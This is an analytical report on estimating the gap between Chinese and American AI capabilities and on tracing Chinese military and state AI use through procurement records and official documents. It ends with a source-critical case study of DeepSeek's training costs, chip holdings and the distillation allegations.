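Epoch AI publishes two easily confused estimates of lag, both based on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In its comparison of countries, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The newest models in that data date from December 2025.

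The other estimate compares open-weight models with closed ones, whichever country they come from. Epoch AI estimates that the best open model was four months behind on average between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. This doesn't measure how far China is behind, because OpenAI and Google have also released open-weight models, and some of Alibaba's models are closed. For much of 2023 and 2024 the best open models came from Meta, so the gap then was partly between two American companies.

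The measured lag depends as much on the rule for a match as on the choice of models. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is clearly better, allowing for the uncertainty in both scores. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months instead of four. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. The first American model to score higher appears to have been Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so under the stricter rule the lag was five months on the day Kimi K2.6 came out. The lag then grows daily until someone releases a better open model.

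Epoch AI says its estimate of the gap between open and closed models may be too low, partly because open models do worse on private tests. Some scores in its index also come from the developers, who may report only the flattering ones. Epoch AI tries to offset this by running its own tests and using independent rankings.

The table lists these estimates alongside Recorded Future's from May 2025. It also includes *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal project that applies the definition of lag to a commercial index from the company Artificial Analysis.

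| Estimate | Models compared | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future, May 2025 | Chinese and American | Public head-to-head ratings | 3–6 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American | Index of many benchmarks | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed | The same index | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American | Nine benchmarks | About 8 |
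| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American | Nine benchmarks | About 6 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and closed | Hacking only | 4–7 |

GLM-5.2 alone is 3.4 to nearly seven months behind, depending on the test. Recorded Future's figure looks low now, and it was probably low for general capability in 2025 too. It is based on ratings of which of two answers people prefer, and a model can write a pleasing answer without being able to complete a long task. The figure still wasn't unreasonable. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a lag of four to eight months for open models, based on other organisations' data. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

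Measures of the gap differ on whether it is growing. UK AISI found it narrowing on hacking, while Epoch AI found a slight widening between open and closed models. In October 2026 the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence said the American lead had shrunk to a record low of 3%, from about 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The 3% comes from comparing DeepSeek's score of 81.1 with Anthropic's 83.4 on LiveBench, a ranking based on questions and puzzles.

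Converting a 3% gap into months requires knowing how fast the best score is rising. If it rises by half a point a month, a 2.3-point gap is almost five months of progress.

Less than two months later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned that the lag could reach nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. The index had recently changed its method, which put Chinese models slightly further behind, and new American models had come out in the meantime. The nine-month figure is a journalist's estimate of what tighter restrictions could do, so it is weaker evidence than the measured lags.

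### The gap between finished models

All these lags are measured between release dates, and a laboratory can finish a model long before releasing it. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model on 1 January, spends five months on safety tests and releases it on 1 June. A Chinese laboratory releases a model with the same score on 1 October, so the measured lag is four months. If the Chinese laboratory finished its model on 1 July and held it for three months, the gap between the finished models was six months.

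gap between finished models = gap between releases + American delay − Chinese delay

Suppose a Chinese model is released four months after an American one. If the American laboratory held its model for one month before release and the Chinese laboratory held its model for three, the Chinese model was finished two months after the American one. If the Chinese laboratory had instead waited six months, its model would have been finished first. Outsiders rarely know either delay, so they usually can't tell from the release dates which model was finished first or by how much.

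The relevant gap depends on the decision being made. Banks and hospitals that want to fix their software before attackers get a powerful hacking model need to know the gap between releases, which is why UK AISI measures it. A government worried about what a rival laboratory is doing in secret needs to know the gap between finished models, which tests of released models cannot measure.

Delays also change over time. In June 2026, Axios reported that the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In November, Tom's Hardware cited a Reuters report that Zhipu had pushed back its releases because it could get fewer advanced chips. Delays for safety tests and delays from chip shortages look the same from outside, but the first kind means the finished model already exists, while the second may mean it doesn't.

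### What the tests cannot show

A laboratory may never release some of its models. It can use them internally to write code, check experiments or produce training material for their successors, and the public would see only a better model later. American laboratories can do this too, so the real lead could be longer or shorter than the measured one.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an essay for ChinaTalk, Qian describes a widespread suspicion in Washington that China has a secret advantage that benchmarks miss. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, thinks this is mostly psychological, since evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind. She is probably right that nobody has produced good evidence of a hidden Chinese lead, but the evaluations she relies on can't rule one out. The shortage of chips is a better reason to doubt a hidden lead,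 because a secret model has to draw on the same limited computing power as the public ones.

Tests also reveal little about training data, because the weights don't include a list of the texts used to train them. A suspiciously good score on a public benchmark is a clue that the developer trained on the questions, but benchmark scores don't show where the rest of the training text came from.

The most disputed example is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It lets a laboratory copy some abilities for much less than it would cost to develop them. Tom's Hardware reports that many people attribute Chinese laboratories' rapid progress to distilling American models, but that several leading Chinese laboratories deny doing so. Benchmarks can't settle the dispute, because a model gets the same score whether its abilities were copied or developed independently.

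Forecasts depend on whether a laboratory relies on copying. One that does can stay a few months behind indefinitely, but it would struggle to take the lead and would fall back if it lost access to the models it copies. The same measured lag could therefore mean that a laboratory is starting to overtake or that it is near the limit of what a follower can do.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. That would fit with American companies putting filters on their public models, which leave rivals with fewer examples of hacking to copy. But K3 also did poorly on the hardest part of the test, as any less capable model would.

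In October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and developers have also been hiding more of their models' intermediate reasoning, which is useful for training a copy. If Chinese progress slowed afterwards, that would be better evidence that it had depended on American outputs. But the US government was tightening access to rented chips in the same months, which could also cause a slowdown, and Tom's Hardware blames both.

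### Are Chinese laboratories closing their best models?

Chinese companies withhold the weights of some models, but in the evidence for 2026 the open models were still at least as good. Alibaba has published many open-weight models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max (September 2025) and Qwen 3.6 Plus (spring 2026) as available only through the company's own service. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.6, which anyone can download, came out three weeks later and scored 151.6. The margins of error overlap, so the two are roughly level. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek all released the weights of major models in 2026.

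Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so testers who wanted results quickly had to work with its hosting arrangements. Without the weights, UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their cyber tests, so their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability rests on a single benchmark and has a wider margin of error than the others.

In that case the gap lasted less than two weeks. With a permanently closed model, the tester has to send every question to the developer's servers. The developer could keep the questions and train on them, so an unpublished benchmark may be useful only once. The developer can also change the model between tests without telling anyone. CAISI avoided both problems with GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro by not using the Chinese companies' services.

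Closing models would also distort the published lags. If Alibaba's closed models moved well ahead of the best open ones, the gap Epoch AI measures between open and closed models would widen even if China as a whole were catching up with the United States. An analyst who used that gap to measure China's progress would wrongly conclude that China was falling behind.

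## Following military and state use through purchasing records

Purchasing records give some evidence of whether an army unit or a ministry uses a Chinese model, which tests of the model's abilities can't show. The records are useful because Chinese public bodies publish many of their calls for bids and contract awards. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes some too, especially when it wants offers from companies it hasn't worked with before.

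### Reading one notice

The buyer usually publishes two documents for a purchase. The first is a request that describes the item, the technical requirements and the deadline. The second is an award notice that lists the winner, the closest competing bids and usually the price. Requests are better evidence of what the buyer wants, and award notices of who supplies it.

A typical example comes from Recorded Future's research on generative AI in Chinese military intelligence. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025) describes a November 2024 tender for a system to spot infectious disease outbreaks from internet data, and the tender's result a month later.

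| Field | What Haver reports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Probably a PLA body; the PLA's disease-control centre very likely supervised the project | Who issued the tender |
| Item | An online early-warning system for infectious disease | Whether it protects soldiers' health or watches other countries |
| Specification | A generative AI model, with modules that collect disease information, combine data and issue warnings | Whose model it uses, and how accurate it has to be |
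| Price | None | The size of the project |
| Winner | Zhongke Wenge came first and Beijing Tianguang Huitong second | Whether the winner delivered a working system |

The two documents prove only that a buyer asked for such a system and that Zhongke Wenge's bid ranked first. The military connection is Haver's judgement, though a reasonable one. The documents also suggest that some part of the army expects a large model to detect an outbreak earlier than ordinary disease reporting does.

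Bid results don't show that anybody uses the system. The top bidder normally gets the contract, but buyers cancel projects and suppliers miss deadlines. A later maintenance contract or upgrade order would be much better evidence of use, so it is worth searching for the same buyer and supplier again a year after the award.

Haver counts this tender as one of three likely attempts by the PLA or the defence industry to acquire generative AI for intelligence purposes. This is a broad use of "intelligence", since any army needs information about epidemics.

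### CSET's studies of the army's AI purchases

Reading many contract notices together can show who the regular suppliers are. CSET first did this for a 2021 study, and its *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* contains the 343 AI-related notices behind that study, from April to November 2020. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 award notices from January 2023 to December 2024 for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*.

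The army published 1,249 AI-related purchasing notices in the last eight months of 2024, more than three times the number in the eight months covered by an earlier study. But the earlier set also included purchases by state-owned defence companies, and the later team used language models to help find relevant notices. The difference between the totals is therefore poor evidence of growth.

McFaul and colleagues found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract, and looked more closely at the 338 that had won two or more. The values below exclude contracts with no published price.

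| Suppliers with at least two contracts | Number | Total value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The biggest winners were the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes, with 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence group, with 90. A CETC institute in Nanjing won a $5.1 million contract for a big-data system. Among companies without declared state ownership, iFlytek Digital won the most contracts, with 20, including one for a system that processes and translates speech.

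iFlytek Digital also shows why the ownership work from a company profile still matters here. Its former parent, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but iFlytek executives were the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group. An analyst who relied on the current shareholder list alone could treat the two companies as unrelated.

The companies without declared state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either other group. McFaul and colleagues conclude that newer private firms now play a substantial part in supplying the army with AI. The published notices probably exaggerate these firms' share, because the army advertises partly to reach newcomers, while established suppliers can get contracts by private invitation, and those contracts never appear in the data.

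McFaul and colleagues also found that private firms won 61% of the contracts they bid for, about the same rate as state-owned companies, and took this as a sign of real competition. But they calculated the rate only for suppliers that had won at least twice. This leaves out the 2,229 bidders that never won, so the rate can't show how hard it is for a new firm to enter the market. The notices also list only the three most competitive bids, which makes every group look more successful than it was.

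The study miscalculates the increase in notices from 2023 to 2024 as 16%. The number rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, which is a 20% increase. The team couldn't compare full years because it was missing a set of contracts from January to April 2023.

The published prices total $535.5 million for 2,090 contracts over two years. China's reported military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year, so either the military spends very little on AI or most of its AI purchases are not made public. McFaul and colleagues say their data almost certainly understate the total because they exclude classified purchases. The researchers don't claim that the public contracts are representative of the rest.

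The records are more useful for finding individual links. ASPI, the Australian institute behind the technology tracker, also rates Chinese universities by their defence ties. It rated East China Normal University "low risk", but the university won five of these contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Eight of the 51 universities with at least two contracts weren't in ASPI's ratings.

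### What the army asks for

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, collected more than 9,000 requests from the same two years. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Another was for a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages, from which users could make deepfakes. None was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues read as a sign of experiments and prototypes.

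That reading is sensible, and it shows why a request isn't evidence of a capability. An army can ask for control of 80 aircraft even if no supplier can provide it. There were fewer than a third as many award notices as requests in the same period. Some requests may be repeats, and some awards may have come in 2025 or never been made public, so the gap doesn't mean that two-thirds of the projects failed. But an analyst can't assume that a request led to a purchase without finding the award.

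Probasco and colleagues didn't count requests by military task, because many were too vague or covered several tasks. The Chinese word for "target" (目标) can mean something to attack or an object for a camera to detect. In requests about satellites, they couldn't always tell whether an "algorithm" was AI or ordinary orbital mathematics, and they generally included the doubtful cases.

Readers can't easily check these judgements. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues left out citations because of the documents' sensitivity, though they invite questions about sources. Recorded Future likewise does not share its procurement documents. Other analysts therefore have to rely on whatever notices they saved themselves.

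### Patents, articles and contracts in the Recorded Future study

In her study, Haver used several kinds of evidence to support different claims, and the strength of each claim depends a good deal on the kind of evidence behind it.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Military researchers expect generative AI to help with intelligence but worry about its errors | Articles in the army's newspaper and in academic journals |
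| Researchers adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model for military open-source intelligence | A journal article by the researchers themselves |
| A defence institute designed a model trained on secret as well as public intelligence | A patent application |
| The PLA and the defence industry have probably bought generative AI for intelligence | Three procurement records |
| The army adopted DeepSeek's models quickly in early 2025 | More than 150 mentions in procurement records |
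| The army probably uses DeepSeek's models for intelligence | A contractor's statements about its own product |

The patent application came from a research academy belonging to NORINCO, a state-owned arms maker. The inventors propose adapting ChatGLM, a model from Zhipu and Tsinghua University, with data from spies, intercepted signals, satellite imagery and other sources. Haver dates the filing to October 2024 in her main text and to December in her summary. The application is good evidence that the academy has thought in detail about how to do this, but not that it has the spies' reports to train on or that the model works.

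Contracts are better evidence of actual use, but there are few of them. Besides the three likely purchases, Haver found 15 possible ones with too little detail to judge. Several of her 150 mentions of DeepSeek come from the same documents, so they represent fewer than 150 documents. The mentions show interest in DeepSeek but not what the army does with it.

The claim about intelligence comes from TRS, a Chinese software company that says it built an open-source intelligence model on DeepSeek's technology and lists "multiple defense departments" among the customers. Haver warns that sellers have an incentive to exaggerate how well their tools work. TRS's sales figures suggest modest use at most. The company reported 25 million yuan of revenue from open-source intelligence in 2024 and 90 new defence customers. Even if those 90 had provided all the revenue, they would have paid an average of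 less than 280,000 yuan (about $38,000) each.

A notice that names a commercial model also doesn't show that the model's developer took part. A contractor can install an open-weight model such as R1 or Llama on an army server without telling the company that made it. Haver acknowledges this and warns that developers of open models may be helping China's military unintentionally. She includes no replies from the developers she names, so readers can't tell which would dispute the connection.

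Haver's weakest inference of this kind concerns an institute of the state shipbuilding group. In August 2024 the institute asked for a tool that could score a model's answers "based on an OpenAI interface". Haver concludes that it was probably seeking OpenAI's technology. That is possible, but many other developers have copied the interface's format so that customers can switch models without rewriting their software. The institute could therefore have planned to use the tool with a Chinese model.

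### Does more buying mean a technology is ready?

Datenna uses purchasing records more ambitiously, to judge when a technology is ready for use, as in its case study of laser ceramics. It treats research grants, patents and purchases as successive stages of development.

*New Breakthroughs Empower the Hurricane-3000* (Suprani, Burke and Plantenga, 2026), a Datenna briefing, uses research projects, patents and procurement contracts to track high-power microwave weapons, which disable drones by damaging their electronics. It found that research projects peaked between 2014 and 2018 and that patent filings began to decline in 2023. Procurement contracts rose from 21 in 2020 to 153 in 2024. The briefing calls this an eight-fold increase, although it is closer to seven-fold, and concludes that it "signalled clearly that the technology was ready for production". NORINCO unveiled its Hurricane microwave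 weapons in 2024.

Datenna's account is plausible, and the weapons exist. But the firm published it almost two years after the unveiling, when it already knew the outcome. The rise in contracts could also have come from more research. The most active buyer was CETC's 12th Research Institute, and an institute that buys components and test equipment may still be building prototypes. Suprani and colleagues treat continued purchases of test equipment as a sign that reliability problems remain unsolved.

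Demand could have risen for other reasons too. Most of the contracts were for microwave-generating vacuum tubes, which are also used in radars, communications satellites and particle accelerators. Jamestown Foundation's *Weaponizing the Electromagnetic Spectrum* links the army's interest in microwave weapons to the war in Ukraine. An army worried about drones may spend heavily on a technology that isn't ready.

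The rise could also come partly from how Datenna collects its data. Datenna's *China's Vacuum Electronic Devices as High-power Microwave Sources* (2026), the longer report from February, describes an eight-fold rise in procurement "announcements", and one contract can produce several. The report put Datenna's whole database at more than 5 million procurement records, and the August briefing put it at more than 13.1 million. If the database covers recent years better than earlier ones, procurement of almost any technology will appear to rise.

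Suppose, hypothetically, that Datenna's database held 200,000 notices for 2020 and a million for 2024. The microwave contracts would then have risen from 1.05 to 1.53 per 10,000 notices, an increase of less than 50%. Datenna could do this calculation with the real totals, and a customer should ask for it. Repeat orders for the same part in growing quantities, or contracts to train soldiers and supply spares, would be better signs of production.

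Datenna also reports that NORINCO has almost no public patents on microwave weapons, and adds, "Absence of records is itself an intelligence signal." In this case it probably is, because NORINCO has shown such a weapon in public. But a company with no patents in a field usually doesn't work in it.

CSET's AI data show little sign of a move to production. The total value of the army's AI contracts rose by 12.5% between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024, but the number of notices rose faster. The average value per notice therefore fell from about $157,000 to $147,000, assuming that a similar share of notices had prices in both years. The lower average and the short deadlines in the requests look more like continued experimentation.

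A flat trend can also mislead. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024) reports no significant fall in the AI chips that military-linked buyers acquired after the United States tightened its export controls in 2022. The controls may have failed, or the buyers may have switched to Chinese chips. Purchasing notices from 2022 and 2023 mention "NPU" chips, for example, a term Huawei also uses for its Ascend processors.

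### Looking for AI in official documents

Government staff can use free chatbots without their office buying any AI. To look for such use, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, collected 3,068 government documents from six Chinese and four American sources, dated 2021 or between 2024 and April 2026. They ran the documents through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, which divides each document into passages, classifies each one, and reports the fraction it classifies as AI-written.

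Every source scored close to zero in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. By 2026, four of the ten showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. The internet regulator, the CAC, scored 0.13 and the science ministry scored 0.11, which were among the highest Chinese scores. A score of 0.13 could mean that AI wrote 13 of the CAC's 100 documents in full, or about an eighth of each one. The ministry's score is based on 42 documents and is much less certain, with a true value that could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.21.

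The Chinese sources averaged 0.07 and the American ones 0.05, but the margins of error overlap heavily, so this doesn't show that Chinese officials use AI more. Atkinson and O'Bryan also note that the two countries publish different kinds of document. In the American sample, signs of AI appeared in an army journal and in news from a military research agency, but not in documents closer to policy. One of the policy sources, the White House science office, supplied only five documents for 2026.

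The biggest doubt is whether Pangram works well in Chinese. The company says it does, but there has been little independent testing, and Pangram helped to fund the study. The low scores from 2021 show that the program doesn't mistake the repetitive style of Chinese official writing for a machine's, but they don't show how much machine-written Chinese it misses. Light editing by an official might be enough to hide the use of AI.

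Pangram's scores also can't show what officials use AI for. A press officer may have used a chatbot to edit a speech, while analysts in the same office use no AI, or use a model whose output stays internal. The sample's 329 commentaries from the army's newspaper are similarly poor evidence about military planning. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest using changes in the scores to decide where to look more closely, for example by searching an office's procurement records. A contract might also identify the model, which the scores don't.

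## Putting the sources together in the case of DeepSeek

The Chinese army adopted DeepSeek's models in early 2025, within weeks of most foreign investors first hearing of the company. DeepSeek had already been publishing papers about its models and computers throughout 2024. Outsiders have since argued about what the models cost, how many chips the company has and whether it copied OpenAI. Several of the most repeated figures in that argument come from a single source.

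### What was public before January 2025

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading. According to the SemiAnalysis article *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before the US restricted their export, and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023.

That article dates from 31 January 2025, when the company was already attracting wide attention. But DeepSeek's engineers had described the chips in August 2024 in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), which explains how they built a cluster of 10,000 A100s for about half the price of Nvidia's standard design. The figures are consistent, since about 1,250 servers with eight chips each make 10,000. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of both companies, is one of the paper's authors.

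The models were public too. DeepSeek-V2 came out in May 2024 with a new method that cut the memory a model needs to keep track of a conversation by about 93%. In November the company announced R1-Lite, a model that works through problems step by step. The Diplomat reported in December that R1-Lite solved 52.5% of a set of advanced maths problems, compared with 44.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview, until then the leader. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes Liang telling an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the bans on advanced chips were.

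Later in December, DeepSeek published the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which included the cost figure that would become famous. It also mentions that the company had trained V3 partly on the output of a "DeepSeek-R1 series" of models, so a careful reader knew before R1's release on 20 January 2025 that a full version existed. In the following week Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, which Recorded Future calls the largest such loss in US history.

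### Why investors were surprised anyway

Patel and colleagues say they had been writing about DeepSeek for months and that the American public hadn't cared. They link to the earlier articles, so readers can check the claim. They are probably the clearest case of outsiders who were right in advance, though being right about DeepSeek's quality is different from predicting a crash.

The Diplomat reported R1-Lite's win but drew only part of the conclusion. The same article named another start-up, 01.AI, as China's top performer, based on users' votes. It also described a collapse in Chinese venture capital, with yuan funds raising $5.38 billion in 2024, down from a peak of $125 billion in 2017. A reader who relied on the funding figures would have concluded that Chinese start-ups were in deep trouble. DeepSeek had no outside investors, so the commercial databases had no funding rounds to record.

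The missing rounds explain why people who rely on those databases missed the company, but not why everyone else did. Distrust may have played a part, since some observers doubted DeepSeek's training figures, and R1's downloadable weights let them test the model themselves. But the simplest explanation, that very few investors were looking, fits the dates best, because the cost figure had been public for weeks before the shares fell.

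An investor with complete information about DeepSeek still wouldn't have known what to do with Nvidia shares. Patel and colleagues thought cheaper models would increase demand for chips, and noted that H100 rental prices were rising as the shares fell.

### What the training figures measure

DeepSeek reported that V3 took 2,664,000 chip-hours of main training, 119,000 to extend the length of text it can handle and 5,000 for final adjustments. The total, 2,788,000 chip-hours, is about 57 days on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost $5.576 million.

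DeepSeek reported the GPU hours as fact but assumed the price of $2 an hour, which it probably didn't pay anyone because it runs most of its own data centres. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates the hours independently from the model's size, using a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Its estimate of 2.5 million hours is within about 10% of DeepSeek's figure, but its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing. Anyone can confirm the model's size from the released weights, so this check of the hours depends very little on DeepSeek's honesty. However, it can't show how many failed or experimental runs came before the final one.

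DeepSeek's claim looks impressive but not absurd next to other developers' figures. Meta's Llama 3.1, a comparable or weaker model, took 30.84 million H100 hours, about 11 times as many GPU hours as DeepSeek reported for V3. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss, although that model is newer and much smaller than V3.

Patel and colleagues call the $6 million headline wrong, and compare it to quoting one item on a bill of materials as the price of the whole product. This doesn't contradict DeepSeek, which had written that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, a caveat the headlines left out.

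In September 2025 DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in *Nature* and gave its training cost as $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that this is on top of the roughly $6 million spent on V3, the model R1 was built from. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* and other reports treated $294,000 as the whole cost. The Reuters story, in CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, compares the cost of R1's last training stage with that of an entire model, by citing a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that training a foundation model had cost "much more" than $100 million.

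The Reuters figures are also inconsistent. Reuters reported that R1 trained for a total of 80 hours on 512 H800s, which at $2 per chip-hour comes to about $82,000, not $294,000. HyperAI Super Neural's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover* adds that an earlier version, R1-Zero, had trained for about 198 hours. Together the two runs cost about $285,000, close to the reported total. But HyperAI Super Neural gives 648 chips instead of 512, which would raise the cost to $360,000. Somebody probably misread "64×8", which is 512.

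The *Nature* figure also weakens an inference by Patel and colleagues. The first R1 paper left out the computing used, and they concluded that DeepSeek was hiding how many chips it had. At $2 an hour, $294,000 buys 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 took. The Chinese company MiniMax reported that a similar stage for its M1 model used 512 H800s for three weeks and cost $530,000. DeepSeek may therefore have had a more ordinary reason for leaving the figure out. However, both figures come from the companies themselves, and peer review can't verify how much computing they used.

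### How many chips?

Patel and colleagues believed in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 "Hopper" chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. They put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion. Other people later quoted 60,000, which sounds like a higher estimate. It is the same one with the 10,000 older A100s added:

| Chip | SemiAnalysis's estimate | Could DeepSeek have bought it legally? |
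|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes, in 2021 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, until the rules tightened in October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Not after October 2022 |

The 50,000 Hopper chips are also not equivalent to 50,000 H100s, as Patel and colleagues themselves pointed out. If each H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, the 50,000 chips are equivalent to roughly 24,500 H100s. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, and they are spread across several locations.

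DeepSeek could own 50,000 chips and still have trained V3 on 2,048. If the 20,000 H800s and H100s ran for a whole year, they would provide 175 million chip-hours, and V3's final run would use 1.6% of that. The rest could go to experiments, serving users and trading. The $5.576 million figure covers only the final run, while the $1.6 billion figure covers the company's whole stock of servers.

The $1.6 billion is still hard to check, because SemiAnalysis sells its detailed model to subscribers. High-Flyer's initial funding of DeepSeek was reportedly $420 million, about a quarter of that sum. Either the fund put in more money later or the estimate includes machines it bought for itself. Patel and colleagues are more confident that hardware spending exceeded $500 million. DeepSeek's job advertisements, which cited tens of thousands of chips, support the general scale, although recruiters may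 exaggerate.

The sources do conflict over the H100s. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of them after the export ban. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Nvidia later confirmed that it had delivered the H800s described in the *Nature* paper before the restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. That confirmation covers only 512 chips and does not settle whether DeepSeek also had H100s. Nvidia may not know about chips smuggled to DeepSeek.

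### The House committee's case

In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. Its evidence is much stronger for some claims than for others.

The ownership section is the most solid. A partnership in Ningbo holds 99% of DeepSeek, and Liang has a majority stake in the partnership, so he controls the company. An ordinary company profile would have included this.

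The committee calls it "highly likely" that DeepSeek distilled American models. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. OpenAI is well placed to know because it can see its customers' accounts, but it is also a competitor, and the committee published none of the account records. OpenAI also points out that R1's phrasing resembles that of its own models. This is weaker evidence, because R1 could have picked up the phrasing from the large amount of ChatGPT text on the web. DeepSeek denies that its success depended on rivals' outputs, according to Scientific American. The two companies could both be right if DeepSeek used some of OpenAI's output but could have succeeded without it.

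The committee relied on SemiAnalysis for its chip numbers. It wrote that DeepSeek reportedly uses tens of thousands of chips "currently restricted" from export. Huot-Marchand (2025) reports in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* that Washington told Nvidia only on 15 April that it would need a licence to sell H20s to China. The committee's report came out the next day. "Currently restricted" was accurate, but it covered 30,000 chips that DeepSeek could have bought legally the week before.

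The committee also pointed to Singapore, where the authorities had charged three people in connection with illegal exports to DeepSeek. If the case produces shipping records, they could be the best evidence of all. The committee also argued that many of Nvidia's sales go through Singapore while few of its chips do. That is a fair reason to ask about smuggling in general, but it is not evidence about DeepSeek.

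Some claims rest on much weaker evidence. The committee lists the military research of one of Liang's university teachers among DeepSeek's state ties. Its report opens with an unnamed American executive's estimate that the US lead is "closer to three months". A year later, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited Epoch AI's average of seven months in testimony to the same committee.

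None of this justifies dismissing DeepSeek. Huot-Marchand quotes a warning from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, against treating the company's achievements as merely theft and propaganda.

### Copies that look like confirmation

Several claims became stronger as people repeated them. The Republican majority of the House Select Committee on the CCP announced the findings in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). The press release misspells Liang's name and changes the substance of the findings. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* made a smaller change to SemiAnalysis's estimate.

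| Original claim | Later version |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek has "access to" about 50,000 chips (Patel and colleagues) | DeepSeek "operates" about 50,000 chips (Tom's Hardware) |
| SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek has at least 60,000 chips (committee report) | DeepSeek was "reportedly developed using" over 60,000 chips (press release) |
| The chatbot alters or suppresses answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases (committee report) | More than 85% of its responses are manipulated (press release) |
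| A government innovation zone where DeepSeek operates follows "Xi Jinping Thought" (committee report) | DeepSeek's owner is "ideologically aligned" with it (press release) |
| Distillation is "highly likely" (committee report) | DeepSeek trained on unlawfully obtained material (press release) |

The Democratic members' version, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025), came out the same day and kept the hedged wording on distillation. Claims Journal (2025) traced the figure of 60,000 chips to SemiAnalysis.

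Circular reporting is harder to notice when the source repeating a claim seems to have its own information. In January 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to the commerce secretary about documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia. His letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) quotes "NVIDIA records" crediting an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and stating that V3 required only 2.788 million H800 hours. News reports such as *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (2026) repeated this.

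Both phrases quoted from Nvidia match DeepSeek's V3 paper word for word, so an Nvidia employee almost certainly copied them from there. Although they appear to confirm DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million hours, they add no evidence for it. Nvidia's engineers may well have helped DeepSeek, as Moolenaar says, but the quotations don't show what they did.

In the same letter, Moolenaar states that DeepSeek steals intellectual property from American companies and cites the committee's own 2025 report, which had called this only "highly likely".

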